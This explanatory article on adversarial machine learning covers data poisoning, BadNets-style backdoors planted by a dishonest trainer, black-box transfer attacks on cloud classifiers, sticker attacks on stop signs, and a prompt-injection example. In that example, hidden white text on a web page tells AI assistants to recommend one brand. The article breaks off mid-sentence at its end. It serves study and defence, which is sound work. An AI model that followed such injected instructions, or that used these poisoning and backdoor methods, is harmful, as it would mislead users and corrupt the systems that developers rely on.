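# Data poisoning and input attacks in cloud training and data sharing

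## Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

Data poisoning and input attacks are two ways to deliberately make a machine-learning model err. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An input attack alters the material a model is given to judge, such as a photograph, sound recording or program file, without changing the model. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks, which exploit how models learn statistical patterns from data, and of defences against them.

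The early cases came from computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites input attacks on spam filters from 2004. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. The subject has grown since then partly because few organisations own all the data and machines that a large model needs. Most therefore rent training from a cloud provider, copy text and images from the web, pool records with other hospitals or firms, or train on what their users type. More examples, and more varied ones, generally make a model more accurate, but gathering them in these ways also lets more outsiders influence what it learns. It is not obvious how much of that influence a developer can detect by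 monitoring the data, the training or the finished model.

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the label "stop sign". Models have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Before training, the parameters are typically random and the outputs are useless. Each training example pairs an input with the correct answer, called its label. The training program runs the model on the input, computes a loss (a number that grows as the output gets further from the label) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often many times.

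Write $f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, $D$ for the dataset and $L$ for the loss. Training looks for

$$\hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f_\theta(x),\, y),$$

the parameters with the lowest total loss on the examples. The notation $\hat\theta(D)$ makes the dependence explicit: a different dataset generally yields a different model. Developers then measure accuracy on examples that they kept out of training. If the result satisfies them they usually freeze the parameters, although some systems go on learning while in use.

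In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) attributes both kinds of attack to the fact that a model learns patterns without learning concepts. A model trained on pictures of stop signs learns patterns of pixels, such as large red areas and the shapes of four letters, but has no concept of a sign. The examples are its only source of knowledge, so an attacker can poison the model by planting errors among them. Input attacks work because the patterns are also brittle. A dataset contains a finite number of variations on a stop sign, and an attacker can create any number of others, for instance by adding tape. Comiter acknowledges that working products often add hand-written rules to what the model has learned, but he doubts that this removes the weakness.

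### From collected data to a model in use

Many parties handle the data for a large model before anyone uses the result. When the data are collected, contributors can include the author of any web page that a crawler visits, a hospital that shares records, or a customer who types into a chatbot. An attacker may not need to touch the records. Comiter points out that someone who knows what a system observes can change their own behaviour so that uncompromised equipment stores misleading data. Lohn gives the example of a malware author who first distributes a harmless program resembling the planned malware, hoping that antivirus software will learn to treat such code as safe.

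Labels may come from employees, paid annotators, users or another program. Services that collect suspicious files accept them from anyone and label them with existing antivirus engines, so submitters choose the file but not its label.

Once data is stored, the operators of the servers can also tamper with it, as can anyone who breaks into those servers. Many large public datasets are lists of labels and links to images or texts stored on other people's machines. Vassilev and colleagues observe that usually no single organisation controls all the data used to train a large general-purpose model.

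Training commonly has two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of raw data. For a language model, the task is to predict the next piece of text, which needs no human labels. Whoever runs the machines at this stage can alter the data, code, parameters and random numbers used in training. A customer who outsources training gives that power to the provider and its staff, and the maintainers of open-source libraries can also influence training indirectly. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with fewer, better examples. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, people wrote example answers and compared the model's outputs. The developers trained a second model on those comparisons and used its scores to adjust the first. Anyone who writes answers or ranks outputs can therefore influence the result. Often a different firm does the fine-tuning, starting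 from a downloaded pretrained model whose history it cannot inspect.

Once the model is in use, inputs can come from its users, from anyone who can place an object in front of a camera, or from anyone who can edit a web page that a chatbot fetches. If the developer later trains on users' conversations with the chatbot, those users also become contributors of training data.

When training is outsourced, the provider can alter nearly everything involved, but it is a single known party bound by a contract. Pooled data may come from thousands of contributors, most of them unknown to the developer, though each can alter only its own share. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates, so each controls its updates instead of a set of records in the pool.

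### Definitions and formulas

In 2019, Comiter divided attacks into input attacks, which manipulate what goes into a system, and poisoning attacks, which corrupt the process that creates it. He counts as poisoning any tampering with the dataset, exploitation of weaknesses in the learning algorithm, or replacement of the finished model file on a server with a doctored one. Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning more finely, using "data poisoning" only when the attacker controls part of the training data and "model poisoning" when the attacker controls the parameters. Data poisoning covers adding, altering, removing or relabelling examples. They call an input attack "evasion" and the altered input an "adversarial example". They class most attacks on finished language models as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model.

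The taxonomy also sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and parameters, a black-box attacker can at most submit queries and read the answers, and many realistic cases fall between them. What an attacker can change or reach matters as much. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, which outsourcing and pooling put into different hands:

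| Capability | Who may hold it | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Web authors, data contributors, users whose text enters training, the trainer | Data poisoning |
| Label limit (no say over the labels) | Contributors whose examples someone else labels | "Clean-label" poisoning, with correctly labelled examples |
| Model control | The trainer, a supplier of pretrained models, a participant in federated learning | Model poisoning |
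| Source code control | The trainer, maintainers of software libraries | Backdoors and other tampering through the training code |
| Testing data control | Anyone who supplies an input or physically alters an object | Input attacks; setting off a backdoor |
| Query access | Any customer of a hosted model | Input attacks without inside knowledge; extraction of private information |

In symbols, an input attack takes a fixed model $f_{\hat\theta}$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises the loss:

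$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_{\hat\theta}(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. Lohn ran such a search on a photograph of Healy Hall, a towered building at Georgetown. A common image classifier first labelled the photograph a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After barely visible changes, it labelled the photograph a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The search used a published method and a free cloud processor.

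A poisoner cannot set the parameters directly, and instead chooses a set $P$ of extra examples so that the parameters fitted to the enlarged dataset serve the attack:

$$\max_{P}\; G\big(\hat\theta(D\cup P)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(D\cup P)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} L(f_\theta(x),\,y).$$

$G$ scores how well the resulting model serves the attacker, for instance by its error on a chosen item. Altering or deleting existing records has the same form, with a changed $D$. Vassilev and colleagues call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. To judge a candidate $P$ exactly, the attacker would have to train the model again. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, such as giving examples the wrong labels, or designing the poison against a substitute model and relying on it to work on the real one too.

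Both formulas describe an attacker who solves an optimisation problem, but defenders often face attackers who use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

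### A worked example

Suppose each item is a single number and there are two classes. Class A's training examples are 0, 1 and 2, and class B's are 8, 9 and 10. The model computes the mean of each class and assigns a new item to the class with the nearer mean. The means are 1 and 9, so the boundary is at 5, and an item at 6 goes to B.

An attacker who wants that item classified as A can move it from 6 to 4.9. The boundary stays at 5, so anyone else's item at 6 is still classified as B.

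A poisoner acts earlier, adding one training example at 17 with the label A. The mean of class A becomes (0 + 1 + 2 + 17) / 4 = 5, and the boundary moves to (5 + 9) / 2 = 7. The model now assigns every item between 5 and 7 to A, including an unaltered item at 6, no matter who submits it. It still classifies all six original examples correctly, so a developer who tested it only on those would see perfect accuracy.

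The point at 17 stands out from the rest of class A, and a developer who plotted the data would probably remove it. The attacker has less conspicuous choices. Adding a single point at $z$ with the label A puts the boundary at $(39+z)/8$ for any $z$ below 33, so any such $z$ above 9 is enough to move the item at 6 into class A. A point at 10 would be enough, and that value already occurs in the data, although under the other label.

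Now suppose an honest annotator labels the items, giving A only to those below 5. One added point can then move the boundary no further than 5.5. Four correctly labelled points at 4.9 move it to about 6.1. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors in real models also typically need more poisoned examples.

### Timing, access, harm and repair

An input attack takes effect when the model receives the altered input. Poisoned data has to be in place before or during training, and may have no visible effect until long afterwards.

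The two attacks are harder to rank by the access they need. Anyone can send an input to a public service, whereas poisoning requires some influence over training, and Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to mount in the real world for that reason. Lohn stresses that neither attack requires breaking into the system, and considers data poisoning possible against nearly all models. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because influencing training is difficult when a firm uses its own locked records but not when it uses the open web. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work in which an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of public datasets.

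An input attack harms those who rely on the model's answer to the altered input, which can be a large group if the input is a road sign that many cars pass. Poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it, including firms that build further products on it. The altered boundary at 7 stays in every copy of the model until somebody corrects it. An input attack ends with its input, but the attacker may be able to reuse the method. Comiter describes an attacker who tries random changes on an online content filter until one gets through, then applies that change to later uploads.

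The two differ most in repair. If the developer finds the point at 17, deleting it and refitting brings the boundary back to exactly 5. For a large model, refitting may be very expensive, and finding the point is harder still. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces an attack noticed in use back to the training examples responsible for it. Other methods prune or fine-tune a model that the developer already suspects is poisoned.

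An input attack leaves no poisoned training data to delete. The developer could move the boundary from 5 to 4.5, so that the item at 4.9 would again go to B, but the attacker could then submit an item at 4.4, and honest A items between 4.5 and 5 would be misclassified. Real defences involve the same kind of trade-off. Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result, though typically only for some inputs. Lohn concludes that such weaknesses often cannot be patched as ordinary software can.

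### What a poisoner may want

Poisoning attacks also differ in their aims, which largely determine whether monitoring will find them. Availability poisoning is meant to make the model perform badly in general. In the example, a point at 37 labelled A would pull the mean of A up to 10, above the mean of B. The boundary would lie at 9.5, with class A now on the upper side, and the model would misclassify four of the six original examples. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks usually detectable because standard measures of accuracy fall sharply.

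Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases without changing the rest, as the point at 17 does for the item at 6. Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before or during training. One early method drops any example that lowers accuracy when added. If accuracy were measured on the six original examples, this method would reject the point at 37 but keep the one at 17. It would reject both only if the developer had guessed where to look and also kept test items between 5 and 7. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against, and cite a proof that defence is sometimes impossible when the target is a whole subgroup of the data.

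A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger might be a sticker that makes a poisoned classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. To show this in the example, each item needs a second number, which is 0 in ordinary items and 20 in items that carry a mark. The poisoner adds one marked item with a first number of 9 and the label A. The mean of class A is now (3, 5), and the mean of class B is (9, 0). Among ordinary items, the boundary falls at about 3.9, and all six original examples are still classified correctly. A marked item is assigned to A if its first number is anywhere between 0 and 20, so the attacker can make the classifier assign any B item to A by adding the mark.

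A backdoor attack usually requires access to the training data, to plant an association with a trigger, and to the later input, to present that trigger. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that needs both. They add that control of the source code can replace control of the data, particularly when a customer has outsourced training to a more powerful party. Accuracy on ordinary test items reveals little about a backdoor because those items do not contain the trigger. Searching the training data works better when a relatively large part of it is poisoned, but stealthy attacks keep that part small. More fundamentally, Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

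## Input attacks on models hosted in the cloud

A company that hosts a model in the cloud can keep its parameters secret and show customers only its answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tested how much protection this secrecy gives by attacking classifiers trained and hosted by the commercial services MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels each service returned. All three services misclassified most of the altered images.

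The researchers attacked models in their own accounts, so nobody else was affected. They uploaded MNIST, a public collection of small images of handwritten digits, and each service automatically trained a classifier on it. MetaMind took 36 hours and reported an accuracy of 94.97 percent, but gave no access to the training algorithm or the parameters. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers were meant to train the Google service on their own data. Google's Cloud Vision was a ready-made classifier that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data, so the 2016 result does not directly apply to it.

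### Building a substitute

The attacker first builds a local stand-in for the hidden model, called a substitute. The attacker sends a small number of typical inputs to the service for labelling and trains the substitute on the results. The first substitute is poor, so the attacker shifts each input slightly in a direction that strongly affects the substitute's answer, asks the service to label the shifted inputs, and trains again on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the number of examples. Papernot and colleagues also tried sending random noise, but substitutes trained on the resulting labels did not learn the task.

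The attack on MetaMind started with 150 MNIST images that the service had not trained on. After six rounds, the substitute model classified 81.20 percent of the remaining test digits correctly, much worse than the service itself. The attack could still work because it only required the substitute's decision boundaries to roughly match the hidden model's. To check that the attack did not depend on having MNIST images, the researchers started a second run with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. That substitute classified only 67.00 percent of the test digits correctly, yet MetaMind still misclassified 78.72 percent of the images altered using it.

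| Service | Error on ordinary digits | Labels requested | Type of substitute | Altered digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, from 150 MNIST images | about 5% | 9,600 (150 doubled six times) | Neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, from 100 drawn digits | about 5% | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | about 8% | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Amazon | about 8% | 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% |
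| Google | about 8% | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Google | about 8% | 2,000 | Logistic regression | 97.72% |

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service used this method, which may explain why a logistic-regression substitute worked so well after 800 queries. The researchers never found out what Google used. In the runs with 2,000 queries, they extended only a random part of the set in later rounds, which kept the number of queries from doubling each time. All figures in the table are for changes of 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

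### The gradient-sign perturbation

To alter the images, Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had introduced two years earlier. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the method adds

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel, which indicates how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The method keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, $\varepsilon$. Computing the gradient directly requires the model's parameters. The attacker does not have the hosted model's parameters, so they use the substitute's instead.

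A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and the classifier multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. It answers "7" if the sum is above zero and "3" if it is below. Suppose the sum for an image of a 7 is 0.8. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the sum by 0.001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the classifier answers "3". If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the sum would typically move by about 0.03. In an image of 10 pixels, even the best choice of directions would move the sum by only 0.01.

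With $n$ weights of average size $m$, the sum can move by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression that separated MNIST 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, its error rose from 1.6 to 99 percent.

### Why errors transfer to the hidden model

A change computed on the substitute misleads the hosted model only if both are sensitive to the same pixels in the same directions. Papernot and colleagues checked this with a target they had trained themselves, so that they could see its gradients. They compared the signs of its gradients with those of several substitutes. A chi-square test, which measures how far the agreement departs from chance, gave values between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre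 of the image, where the digits are. Models trained to recognise the same digits seem to rely on many of the same pixels, whatever their internal design. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the finding to models of different types, such as a neural network and a logistic regression.

Researchers disagree about why neural networks are vulnerable to input attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were considerably less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2019 explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, who attributed the vulnerability to the dataset. In their view, the data contain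 patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can destroy. Any model trained on the data tends to learn these patterns, so models with different designs make the same errors.

### A shared dataset in place of queries

Papernot and colleagues queried the target model because they assumed the attacker had no large labelled dataset. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker with a labelled dataset from the same source as the target's could train a substitute on it, but collecting and labelling one was expensive. Data sharing removes that expense. If several hospitals pool their labelled scans and pay a cloud provider to train a classifier, any of them can train its own substitute, and so can anyone who later obtains the pool. They can then search for altered scans that the substitute misclassifies for as long as they like. The provider has no sign of the attack until the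 altered scan arrives, because the attacker has sent no earlier queries.

The attacker does not need the same training data, because errors also transfer between models trained on different datasets. The attacker may therefore be able to use a public model that someone else trained.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The cloud experiments altered image files, but an attacker who wants to mislead a car usually has to alter a physical object and cannot control how the camera captures it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that made a classifier classify a stop sign as a 45-mph speed limit sign. To find a pattern that would work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, they optimised it over many photographs of signs, some of them artificially cropped or brightened. They confined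 the stickers to areas shaped like graffiti or abstract art, because people rarely find graffiti on a sign suspicious. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

Researchers photographed road signs with stickers on them from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and then filmed them from a moving car. Abstract stickers worked in all 15 photographs and in 84.8 percent of the video frames. Stickers made to look like graffiti worked in 66.67 percent of the photographs. Against a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, abstract stickers produced the attacker's chosen answer in 80 percent of the photographs and 87.5 percent of the frames. These attacks worked on unaltered classifiers, whereas a sticker used as a backdoor trigger works only on a model that someone has already corrupted.

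Eykholt and colleagues had an easier task than a real attacker would. They knew the parameters of both classifiers and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the attack's success rate fell to 70 percent on the first classifier and 60 percent on the second. A car must also find the sign in the scene, which these classifiers did not do.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tried published attacks, including Eykholt's method, on four car models from major brands. They designed the attacks on public models to hide stop signs and 25-mph signs from the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, 28 failed completely and two worked reliably, so the low overall success rate of 6.67 percent does not mean that every car is safe. The original papers had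 reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred between research models. One likely reason for the difference is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, so an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it. Making a car detect a sign that does not exist is easier, because one false detection is enough.

### Recent image and multimodal models

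The digit and road-sign classifiers that Papernot, Eykholt and their colleagues attacked were small by current standards and recognised at most a few dozen categories. Far larger models have since replaced them, but the newest results do not suggest that size has solved the problem. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, a preprint from September, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 10 commercial multimodal models, which accept both images and text. Without querying these models, they altered photographs so that three public CLIP-type image models would represent each one like a different, chosen picture. One of the public models was trained on LAION-2B, a shared collection of captioned web images.

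On average, the commercial models described the chosen picture in place of the real one 77.1 percent of the time, from 62.3 percent for MiMo V2.5 to 85.7 percent for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4 did so 77.2 percent of the time and Claude 4.6 did so 81.6 percent. Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if another language model rated the two descriptions as sufficiently similar, so the percentages depend on that model and the threshold. No pixel changed by more than 16/255 of the brightness range, about 6 percent. With half that limit, success averaged 47.7 percent on six of the models.

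*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* reports that researchers found in 2017 that attacks rarely transferred if the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that this is no longer much of an obstacle. A 2025 method that used the same three public models succeeded only 36.2 percent of the time on the same commercial models, so attackers have made most of the recent progress in this area. Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably help it resist the attack. On GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64 to 70 percent. The attack also worked on content moderation. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3 percent of unsafe images before they were altered and 9.1 percent afterwards.

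More training data seems to improve robustness only modestly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of about 13 points. These estimates are uncertain because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The attacks were mainly visible changes, such as geometric masks and unusual styles, so the result is weak evidence about Nie and colleagues' small perturbations. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, still failed on 10.3 percent of attacked images. It was trained on a carefully selected dataset and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images.

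### Prompt injection

Language models can also be attacked with ordinary sentences. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the developer's or user's. This is possible because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any web page the chatbot has fetched as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give some parts priority over others, but this priority is learned, and unusual wording can defeat it. The attacker needs no gradients and often no access to the chatbot, only a page that it is likely to read. Images can carry instructions too. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work on "cross-modal" prompt injection against agents that handle several kinds of input.

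The same web page can be both an input attack and data poisoning. Suppose the owner of a headphone review site adds a line in white text on a white background, telling AI assistants to recommend one brand. A chatbot that fetches the page to answer a question may obey. The line does not change the chatbot's parameters, and its effect ends when the page is no longer part of the conversation. Later, a crawler copies the page into the training data for a new model, which learns to predict the words rather than follow the instruction. If many pages contain similar lines, the new model may come to associate the brand with praise and could then recommend its headphones without fetching any page.

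A single web page is unlikely to work well both as a prompt injection and as training-data poison. An injected command has to work in a single reading, whereas poison has to shift the model's parameters, usually through repetition. Deleting the hidden line from the page protects every chatbot that visits it afterwards, but doesn't help a model that has already trained on a copy.

### Input monitoring and adversarial training

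A cloud provider can watch for the queries an attacker uses to build a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues expected very heavy querying to be easy to detect, but noted that several colluding users could split the queries among themselves. 800 queries were enough in the attack on Amazon. This monitoring cannot detect an attacker who trains a substitute on shared data or downloads a public model, but the provider can still examine each input for signs of tampering.

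To defend against prompt injection, a developer can scan fetched pages for text that addresses the model. But recipes, manuals and forum posts are full of legitimate instructions, and a filter that is a language model can also be misled. It is safer to limit what the chatbot may do after reading outside text, for instance by requiring the user's approval before it sends a message. This reduces the damage even when the filter misses an attack.

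Adversarial training changes the model itself. In Goodfellow and colleagues' version, the training program computes a fresh perturbation $\delta$ for each example as the parameters change, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y).$$

Training a digit classifier on gradient-sign examples cut its error on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 91 percent, so the gain came from choosing the most harmful changes, not merely from having more examples.

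The protection gained by training on altered examples depends on the size of the changes. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on changes of 0.3, it misclassified 1.31 percent of transferred examples with changes of 0.3 and 10.30 percent of those with changes of 0.4. When they trained it on changes of 0.15, those rates were 38.54 percent and 71.25 percent. They also tested defensive distillation, which flattens the gradients around the training examples. It stopped a direct gradient-sign attack, but the gradients of an undefended substitute model could still be used to find examples that the defended model misclassified.

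In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published up to 2024, with undefended ones to measure how much accuracy the defense loses on unaltered images. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classified 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 percent under attack. The best undefended model reached 99.5 percent on unaltered images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the defended models averaged 73.12 percent on unaltered images and 46.69 percent under attack, even though no pixel changed by more than 4/255. Their accuracy on unaltered images was, on average, 8.52 percentage points lower than that of undefended models with the same design. For multimodal models, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its AdvXLCLIP models were 10 to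 12 percent more accurate than their closest rivals under transferred attacks, in a test on 100 images.

Cleaning the training data does not stop these attacks, because the attacker has not tampered with that data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST with its correct labels, so a filter for poisoned examples would have had nothing to remove. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the fragile patterns are spread across correctly labelled examples and help the model classify ordinary inputs, so a developer could not remove them without losing some accuracy.

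## The BadNets experiments: a backdoor planted by the trainer

Input attacks work on honestly trained models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest trainer can return an image classifier that performs about as well as an honestly trained one on the customer's tests but misclassifies nearly every image that carries a small mark. The paper is among the first detailed accounts of a backdoor planted through outsourced training, although another group published similar attacks at about the same time.

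In 2017, training a large image network took weeks on many rented processors. Two days before a major conference deadline that year, the price of one of Amazon's 16-processor machines reached its maximum of $144 an hour.

### Two ways of relying on another trainer

In full outsourcing, the customer sends the trainer the data and an architecture, which fixes the number, size and type of the network's layers. The trainer sends back the parameters. A dishonest trainer cannot change the architecture without the customer noticing, but can tamper with almost everything else. This rules out the simplest design for a backdoor, a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The trainer has to fit both the original task and the backdoor into the network that the customer specified.

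In transfer learning, the customer downloads a pretrained model and retrains part of it for a related task. The attacker never sees the customer's new data and doesn't control the retraining, so the backdoor has to survive it.

### Why the acceptance test passes

Gu and colleagues assume that the customer does not fully trust the trainer. The customer keeps a validation set that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches some target $a^*$. The target might come from a contract, or from a simpler model that the customer trained in-house. If a share $q$ of the validation images carry the trigger, the measured accuracy is

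$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trigger}}.$$

The customer does not know the trigger, so $q$ is normally zero and the test measures only $A_{\text{clean}}$. A larger validation set would measure the same quantity more precisely. Even if one image in 1,000 carried the trigger, misclassifying all such images would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A model that learned the trigger at the expense of its ordinary task would fail the test, so the experiments had to show both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

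### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with the MNIST digits and a small convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors called filters across the image. Without a backdoor, the network classified 99.5 percent of test digits correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings, which a hired trainer is free to do.

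One attack made the network classify marked images of one digit as another particular digit. The researchers tried all 90 pairs of original and target digits using the single pixel. The error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and at most 0.09 percent of marked digits failed to get the attacker's label. A more demanding attack made the network classify every marked digit as the next digit up, such as a 3 as a 4. It worked on 99.44 percent of marked digits.

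The researchers also varied the poisoning rate. With more poisoned copies, the backdoor became more reliable but the network made more errors on ordinary digits. The attack still succeeded at 10 percent, the lowest rate they report. Someone who runs the training can easily add that many examples, but an outsider would find it harder to slip that many into another organisation's dataset.

### US street signs

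The next experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which the researchers grouped into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The network had to find and classify the sign in each scene. The researchers pasted a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower onto the lower part of the sign as a trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. They scaled the sticker to the sign but did not adjust it for the angle of view.

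| Attack | Trigger | Honest network, ordinary images | BadNet, ordinary images | BadNet, images with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit raised by one | Bright pixels | 99.50% correct | 99.52% correct | 99.44% given the attacker's label |
| Stop sign to speed limit | Yellow square | 90.0% correct | 89.3% correct | 90.3% given the attacker's label |
| Stop sign to speed limit | Bomb | 90.0% correct | 87.1% correct | 94.2% given the attacker's label |
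| Stop sign to speed limit | Flower | 90.0% correct | 90.2% correct | 93.7% given the attacker's label |
| Any sign to a random wrong label | Yellow square | 90.0% correct | 86.4% correct | 98.7% misclassified |

Gu and colleagues describe the clean accuracy of all three stop-sign BadNets as comparable to the honestly trained network's. That is fair for the yellow square and the flower, but the network with the bomb trigger was almost 3 percentage points less accurate overall, and its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for the honestly trained network. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have rejected that network if they knew what honest training would have achieved, but customers who outsource training usually don't know that.

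The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The BadNet classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This shows that a physical object can trigger the backdoor, as well as a digital edit, but one photograph is much weaker evidence than Eykholt and colleagues' repeated tests.

### How the network learns the trigger

A simplified classifier shows why training produces this behaviour. Let $x$ describe the sign itself, let $t$ be 1 if the sticker is present and 0 otherwise, and let the score be

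$$s = w\cdot x + v\,t,$$

where a positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". On ordinary images $t$ is zero, so $v$ does not affect the loss and training fits $w$ in the usual way. Each poisoned copy of a stop sign has almost the same $x$ as its original but the opposite label. The classifier can fit both only by making $v$ large. If ordinary stop signs score about −4, setting $v$ to 7 raises the score of a marked one to 3 and leaves unmarked ones where they were.

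A neural network does not receive $t$ as an input, so it must compute it from the pixels. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit network that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. They found none in the first layer of the sign network, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But the sign network's last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

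The unpoisoned examples help create the backdoor. A model that sees only marked stop signs labelled "speed limit" could fit them by classifying every sign as a speed limit. Unmarked stop signs with correct labels rule that out and leave the sticker as the feature that predicts the false label. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this effect in language models and an image classifier, showing that adding clean data can strengthen the poison instead of diluting it. Some small sets of poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor on their own, but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

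### Retraining on Swedish signs

To test transfer learning, Gu and colleagues acted as a customer who downloads the US BadNet and adapts it to classify Swedish signs into five categories. This customer keeps the convolutional layers and retrains the three layers after them from scratch on clean Swedish images. Keeping the convolutional layers was common practice because they detect shapes and colours that are useful for many tasks.

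The adapted BadNet classified 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 percent for a network adapted from a clean US model. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for the clean network. The neurons that had responded to the trigger on US signs also responded to it on Swedish ones.

The kept layers could not lose the backdoor, because retraining did not touch them. The new layers had no opportunity to learn to ignore it either. Let $a$ be the activation of a trigger neuron and $w$ the weight that carries it to a neuron in the next layer, whose total input is $z$. Training adjusts $w$ in proportion to

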